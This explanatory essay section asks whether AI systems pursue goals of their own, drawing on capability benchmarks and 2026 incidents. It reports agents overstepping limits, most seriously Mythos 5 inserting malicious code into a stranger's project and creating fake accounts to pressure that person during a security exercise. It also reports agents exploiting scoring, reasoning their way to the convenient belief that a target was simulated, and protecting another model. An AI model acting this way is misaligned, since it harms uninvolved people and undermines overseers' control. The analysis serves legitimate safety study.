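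A chat model that answers a single question receives no information about the results of its answer, but it can compare outcomes described in the question. If someone asks which of two trains to take to a meeting, then asks again in a new conversation and adds that the faster one is running an hour late, the model should recommend the other. The table entry is "weakly" because the model compares outcomes on the user's behalf and its only action is to write the answer. Chat models also make fairly stable choices between tasks, but nobody has established how much of this pattern came from their developers.

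### Time horizons and freelance projects

The best-known figures about frontier agents measure capability. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, reports the length of task that an agent can complete, counted in the time a human expert would need. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. Skilled people attempt most of the tasks to establish how long they take, the agent attempts each task six times, and the researchers fit a curve to its results. In a simple form, the curve is

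P(success) = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^k)

where t is the human time, h is the agent's time horizon and k sets how quickly success declines as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the agent has an even chance. With a horizon of 27 hours and k = 1, it would have a 75 per cent chance at a nine-hour task.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports horizons of up to 27 hours for public models, compared with about an hour in March 2025. The 27-hour figure comes from new, harder tasks with checkable answers, because METR's older task set could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

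METR stresses that the horizon measures the difficulty of a task, so a 27-hour horizon does not mean that an agent can work by itself for 27 hours. METR also notes that agents typically finish several times faster than people, partly because they often need only one attempt to write code that a person would develop by trial and error. A model may therefore need very little persistence to complete a task that requires it from a person.

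The ability to complete long tasks is still some evidence of goal pursuit. METR's typical long task resembles debugging a complex system, where each repair reveals another fault. An agent that finishes such a task has kept working towards the same result while its circumstances changed. METR does not count a thousand one-hour maths problems as a thousand-hour task, because someone could split them among many workers.

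But failure on such a task is weak evidence about whether the agent had a goal, because it may have lacked the skill or been pursuing something else. METR's reviewers look for runs in which the agent exploited the scoring instead of doing the task, and can change the score. An agent that lost points this way may have been highly goal-directed, with a high score as its goal.

The new evaluation also includes tasks that require the agent to judge what a good result would look like. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models designed new tests of AI systems, but METR's staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. An agent could do badly at these tasks because it has no standard of its own or because its standard is poor.

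The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to paid work, with 240 freelance projects in fields such as architecture, game development and data analysis. Half of them took a professional more than 11.5 hours. An agent gets the client's brief and files, and human judges decide whether a reasonable client would accept its work and whether it meets the brief as well as the professional's did. The best agent succeeded on 2.5 per cent of projects in October 2025. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* gives a score of 41.3 per cent for that model and 17.9 per cent for its predecessor, Fable 5.1.

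Fable's score on the index more than doubled between two versions, but it would be odd to conclude that it became more than twice as much of an agent. Everitt and colleagues define goal-directedness as the share of its abilities that a system uses, and by that measure goal-directedness could even have fallen while the score rose. The best agent of 2025 completed 2.5 per cent of the projects. If that was all it was capable of, its goal-directedness was 1, the maximum. A newer agent that was capable of 80 per cent and completed 41.3 would score about 0.52. Nobody has measured how many projects these agents are capable of completing, so the index can't show whether goal-directedness rose or fell.

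The judges also see only the finished work, so they can't tell whether the agent corrected mistakes along the way or got everything right the first time. Mazeika and colleagues left out projects that required dealing with other people, so no client changes the brief or cancels halfway. A cancellation would test goal pursuit better than another completed project would. Because every brief supplies the goal, even a perfect score would not be evidence that an agent forms preferences.

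The high confidence given in the table therefore rests mainly on the experiments in which researchers altered a task and the agents recovered most of their lost performance once they were told what had changed. The long tasks make it less likely that agents are this flexible only in short exercises.

### Agents that got around restrictions in 2026

Several incidents in 2026 show what agents do when the permitted route to a goal is blocked. The most serious happened in July at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes the exercise, in which Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. In nine of 43 runs, the model acted outside the exercise's scope in ways that affected real people and organisations. In the worst run, it tried to insert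 malicious code into a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to pressure that person. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

The conditions were unusually permissive. The testers had deliberately given the agents access to the open internet and turned off some safety filters, according to UK AISI's *Incident Report*.

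Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes milder cases. Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have, reached data that was meant to require a token or a fee, and got around limits in one of its own tools. Anthropic considers the effects minimal.

In September, Anthropic had already analysed four other incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during security exercises. The models had been told that they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. The runs took about 10 to 34 hours of active work. The models kept trying to solve the assigned exercises, and Anthropic found no evidence that they had any other goal.

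### Goal, preference or habit

Getting around obstacles is good evidence of goal pursuit when the agent has to find a new way each time. In one incident Anthropic analysed, Mythos 5 needed an account with an outside service. It tried several ways of meeting the requirements, dropped those that failed and found one that worked. A fixed set of reactions would probably not have covered all those steps. A planner treats a forbidden route like any other unless it takes the prohibition into account when comparing options, so such behaviour can be explained without hostility to the rules.

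How much weight the model gives the prohibition is a question about its preferences. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examined this by replaying the AISI incident in a simulation. When a task becomes too long for the model's context, the scaffold has the model summarise its work and continue from the summary. The researchers took a summary from just before the model submitted its code and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the target was a real person with no part in the exercise. They then either let the model continue or asked it directly about the situation.

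With about four additions, Mythos 5 began to answer more often than not that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. With all 16 additions, it still continued the attack in all 25 runs. When the summary also contained a section telling it not to attack, it continued in 3 of 25 runs.

The model condemned the attack when asked about it, but when left to act, it behaved as if it ranked finishing the exercise above sparing a stranger. This resembles the gap between stated and revealed preferences. Developers are unlikely to have asked for that ranking, so if it is a preference, the model may well have formed it.

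It may instead reflect a mistaken belief. Mythos 5 often wrote that its target was simulated, and attacking a target it believed was simulated doesn't show how it ranks harm to a real one. But Järviniemi and colleagues identified 15 kinds of invalid argument in the models' answers, all of which supported the convenient conclusion that the target was simulated. One treated dates in 2026 as a sign of a fake environment, although it was 2026. When Anthropic gave separate copies of Mythos 5 the outputs from the model's own incident one at a time, without the preceding context, the copies were much more likely to recognise a real system. Evidently, the model could interpret the evidence correctly but interpreted it differently when it had a task to finish.

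The ranking also varies among closely related models. In one of Anthropic's incidents, Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the exercise covered it. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. Järviniemi and colleagues tested eight models in 100 other simulated security exercises. The figures below show the share of runs in which each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise.

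| Model | Attempted delivery | Main reason for holding back |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical barriers |

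GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 have the same score, but GPT-5.5 mostly held back because an attack looked impractical, so it might behave differently if attacking were easier. The low rates of the newer Anthropic models are also hard to interpret, because these models more often suspected that someone was testing their alignment, meaning whether they act as intended. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2 per cent of runs. GPT-6 Astra concluded in 89 per cent of runs that its results were fabricated, so its 32 per cent may not reflect what it would do in a real exercise. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra were not tested. For these reasons, the table entry for the preferences of frontier agents is only "possibly".

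A third explanation is that training made models tend to persist with a task. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that training may have favoured models that reach whatever conclusion lets them complete the task, but they had no access to the training records. Anthropic had access and found no single cause. Biased reasoning appeared in some reinforcement-learning runs but did not become more common as training continued, which counts against the simplest version of this explanation. Adding more alignment training exercises reduced it, so training has some influence on the behaviour.

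In studies of rats, psychologists call a behaviour a habit if it continues after its outcome has lost its value. None of the replays described here tested for this. They changed what the agent knew about the harm to other people, but the data it had to retrieve remained as desirable as before. A test for habit would tell the agent partway through that the organisers had cancelled the exercise and no longer needed the data.

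In one incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to abort its exercise, found that it couldn't, and went on to break into other organisations' systems. A trained tendency to keep working when there is no way to stop may explain this better than commitment to the goal, because an agent that wanted above all to succeed would not have tried to abort the exercise.

On balance, goal pursuit explains how the agents got past obstacles, since they changed their methods as circumstances required. Their persistence most likely comes from training. It is much less certain whether they also rank success above other people's interests, and this may vary between models.

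### What developers report about autonomy and preferences

Developers' accounts of their systems mostly concern autonomy in choosing how to do a task. Anthropic advertises Fable 5.2 as able to work on ambiguous problems for days, check its own work and direct hundreds of subagents, which are copies of the model or other models that take on parts of a job. These claims come from a product page, so they describe the model at its best. Even if accurate, they describe a system that decides how to do a job somebody else has chosen.

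Anthropic first covered model preferences in its system cards, the safety reports it publishes with new models, in May 2025. The card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 (Anthropic, 2025) included a model welfare assessment. Its findings about which tasks the models chose do not show a model abandoning an assigned task for something it preferred.

Some later case studies come nearer to that. Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog describes "agentic misalignment", where a model "pursues its own motivation against a user's instructions". Its examples include protecting another model, influencing an evaluation and steering a human colleague. If an agent protects another model although its task gives it no reason to, the motive can't have come from the assignment. It might still have come from training, or from the many stories in which machines are loyal to each other. These cases are better evidence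 of preference than the July incident, where the aim of finishing the exercise explains nearly all of the behavior, but they don't show how stable such motives are.

### Agents with memory and scaffolds that rewrite themselves

An agent with lasting memory modifies itself through its notes, and the AISI replays show that such text can vary in its influence. Statements of fact in the summary did not stop Mythos 5 from attacking, but a section telling it not to attack usually did. An agent's stored instructions may therefore matter more than the information it stores.

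An agent's notes can also preserve its mistakes. In its original summaries for itself, Mythos 5 used words such as "persona" and "sim" for real people and systems, and Järviniemi and colleagues had to replace them with neutral wording before running their tests. Even then, the further the model got into the task, the more likely it was to answer that its target was simulated. An agent with lasting memory could carry a convenient error from one job into the next and treat it as fact.

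The same mechanism might let an agent acquire preferences after training, if its notes gradually came to favour some kinds of work or some people over others. The summaries in these experiments were used within a single task rather than accumulated over months, so the table does not yet count memory as a way of forming preferences. Confidence in the row is moderate for the same reason.

Scaffolds that rewrite themselves fit the self-modifying level most clearly. Research versions, such as the Darwin Gödel Machine, pursue a score that researchers chose. Nobody has shown one developing its own standard, although the language model inside it might already have preferences.

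Frontier models also help develop their successors. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, quotes Anthropic's statement that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration. Meeting it requires overall capabilities to progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, with AI's own research work as a plausible cause. Cotra thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold, based on METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR warns that much of the evidence has several plausible interpretations, and Anthropic removed from the published version most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

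Even a large acceleration would not change how an individual agent is classified, because helping to train a successor does not change the agent's own weights. It would mean only that Anthropic and its models, taken together, were changing faster.

### Where the four views disagree

| System | Adapts when its effects change | Predictable as an agent | Choice of frame that matters most | Has ends of its own |
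|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam filter | No | Barely | Whether to include the people who retrain it | No |
| Base model | No | Its characters are | Model or character | No |
| Chat model | Within an answer | To some degree | Weights or conversation | No |
| Frontier agent | Yes | Yes | Which parts of the scaffold to include | No |
| Agent with memory | Yes, across tasks | Yes | One run or the whole series | Probably not |
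| Self-rewriting scaffold | Yes | Yes, as seeking a higher score | One version or the whole lineage | No |

The views differ least on the spam filter and most on the systems in the lower half of the table. Mythos 5's behaviour in the AISI replays shows why, because different features of the same record matter under each view.

Under Kenton and colleagues' causal test, whether Mythos 5 was an agent depends on the variable. It was an agent with respect to the data, because it changed its methods when they stopped getting it the data. It showed little sign of being an agent with respect to the stranger's welfare, because its policy did not respond to information about harm to the target, even when the model could state that information correctly.

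A follower of Dennett would look for the beliefs and desires that best predict the model's behavior. A desire to finish the exercise predicts the attack well. The belief is harder to choose, since "the target is real" fits the model's answers to direct questions and "the target is simulated" fits much of its reasoning during the task. Dennett might say that the model has no single belief about the target, only a disposition to answer one way and act another.

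Abel and colleagues would ask whether the model that answered and the model that acted are the same agent. The answer and the action came from separate runs with the same weights, both continuing from the same summary. If the agent is the model, what it said conflicts with what it did. If each run is a separate agent, the two agents disagreed about the attack and neither was inconsistent.

Barandiaran and colleagues would deny that any of this amounts to agency. Mythos 5 worked for hours to get a piece of data that had value only because the organisers of an exercise had chosen it, and it attacked a stranger's project in the process. The stranger had something to lose, but failing to get the data would have left the model unchanged.
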